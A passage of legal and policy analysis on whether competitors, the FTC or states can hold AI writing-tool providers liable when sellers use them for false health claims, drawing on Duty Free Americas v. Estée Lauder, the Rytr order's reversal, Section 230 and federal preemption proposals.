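The Lanham Act lets businesses, but not consumers, sue over false advertising that harms their sales or reputation. In 2015, the Eleventh Circuit held in *Duty Free Americas v. Estée Lauder* that a business can also sue a company that contributes to someone else's false advertising. It was the first federal appeals court to decide the question explicitly.

Duty Free Americas ran airport shops and had stopped buying Estée Lauder's cosmetics after a price increase. When it bid for airport space, rival operators told the airport authorities that its revenue forecasts were unrealistic without those brands. It sued Estée Lauder for contributing to the rivals' statements. The court recognized the legal theory because Congress had put false advertising and trademark infringement in the same provision, and the Supreme Court already allowed contributory claims for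 infringement. It set out two elements:

- Another business engaged in false advertising that injured the plaintiff.
- The defendant contributed to it, either by knowingly inducing or causing it or by materially participating in it.

The second element requires that the defendant intended to participate in the false advertising or actually knew about it, and that the defendant actively and materially furthered it.

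Duty Free Americas lost on the second element. It had alleged that Estée Lauder "knew or should have known" of the statements and, by continuing to supply cosmetics, gave the rivals "the means to continue making the False Claims", wording very close to that of means-and-instrumentalities liability. The court said that selling cosmetics had too little to do with what the rivals told airports, and that an ordinary business relationship was not enough.

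An AI provider would find it harder to use the first part of that answer, because an assistant that drafts a cure claim supplies the false advertising itself. The court also thought a company might be liable if the false advertising would be impossible without its product or service. That would seldom apply to an AI assistant, since a seller can write "reverses arthritis" without help, but it might apply to one that produces thousands of varied pages a month.

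#### How an honest supplement maker would plead the case

To sue the seller who promises to reverse arthritis, an honest maker of turmeric capsules would first have to plead that the seller's claim is false or misleading, can deceive consumers, affects what they buy, involves interstate commerce and reduces the maker's sales. The FTC can win by showing that the seller had no adequate evidence, but a competitor generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading. That is easiest if the page cites a clinical trial that never took place.

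The maker would then have to connect the provider to the claim. The Eleventh Circuit listed four considerations, which correspond to different facts about an AI assistant:

| What the court considers | What the maker could allege |
|---|---|
| How much the defendant and the advertiser communicated about the false advertising | The seller's requests, and the provider's replies to complaints about the account |
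| Whether the defendant encouraged it | A template that the provider promotes for cure claims |
| Whether it is serious and widespread | Thousands of cure claims from one account |
| Whether the defendant refused in bad faith to use a clear contractual power to stop it | Terms that let the provider suspend the account, which it left open |

The maker should send the provider links to the pages and the evidence against them before suing. If the provider then kept drafting cure claims for the account, the maker could plead actual knowledge without seeing the provider's logs.

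A provider that avoids learning about deceptive uses of its tool may also be at risk. In 2019 the Eleventh Circuit upheld a trademark judgment against the landlords of a discount mall whose subtenants sold fake Ray-Ban and Oakley sunglasses, treating the landlords' willful blindness as sufficient knowledge (Berger Singerman's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Landlord Liability for Infringing Acts of Its Tenants* (2019)). *Duty Free Americas* borrowed from trademark law, so a court might apply the same rule to a provider that ignores its own automated flags. But *Duty Free Americas* itself refers to actual knowledge, and the provider would argue that the standard requires it.

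The invention version is one of the FTC's best cases, but the knowledge requirement makes it a poor one for a competitor because the provider does not know about the seller's page. The competitor's best case is the high-volume version, once someone has complained.

A competitor that wins can recover its losses and the defendant's profits, money that the FTC can no longer obtain under Section 13(b). But any competitor that sues would still face a Section 230 defense. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property claims, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019) that a false advertising claim does not fall within it merely because the claim arises under the Lanham Act. *Duty Free Americas* binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, although judges elsewhere may follow it.

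### What a later Commission could do

A later Commission could sue another provider without reopening the Rytr case, because the set-aside order is not a regulation. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. It must give a fuller explanation if companies have relied on the old policy. To justify the change, a later Commission could argue that the Commission never explained in its 2025 order why text written by Rytr's model was not Rytr's own.

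In the high-volume version, once the provider's staff had read the complaints, it would not need to change position at all.

The order would hinder a later Commission more if it sought refunds under Section 19, because a provider accused of obvious dishonesty could reply that the FTC had said in 2025 that similar conduct was lawful. That reply would be strong for the provider of a tool like Rytr's but weak for one that ignored complaints. The FTC must also begin its proceeding within three years of the conduct, so a Commission that reversed its position and began one in January 2029, when the next president takes office, could seek refunds only for conduct since January 2026.

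The change could come earlier, but Congress cannot force it. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026. The Democratic majorities can hold hearings, and the Senate can refuse to confirm new commissioners, but only the Commission can decide to bring an FTC case.

There would be little point in restoring the Rytr order itself, since Rytr withdrew its review option in 2024.

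### Federal attempts to displace state law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, eleven days before the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. The executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflict with national AI policy (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The law firm Taft notes in *Executive Order 14365* that the executive order does not overturn any state law by itself.

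The order also directed the FTC to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In July 2026 the FTC proposed treating such laws as preempted (overridden) where they conflict with federal regulation, citing Colorado's AI Act as an example. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Even if the FTC is right, its argument would not cover a false cure claim, because that is not a truthful output.

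Only Congress could clearly displace state consumer law, and it has shown little interest in doing so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The main House bill a year later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), was much narrower than the moratorium. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand even in those three areas.

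One line in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) poses a more serious threat to state cases. The framework recommends that Congress let states keep enforcing general anti-fraud and consumer protection laws, including against AI developers. But it also recommends that states not be allowed to penalize developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The law firm Alston & Bird considers the scope of this second recommendation unclear.

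If Congress enacted that line, the old dispute over whether means-and-instrumentalities liability is direct or secondary would decide many state cases. A state could argue that a provider whose model makes up a cure claim is liable for its own false statement. This would be harder to argue in the high-volume version if the seller supplied every claim, because the provider's offense would be continuing to help someone else break the law. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause does not include the recommendation.
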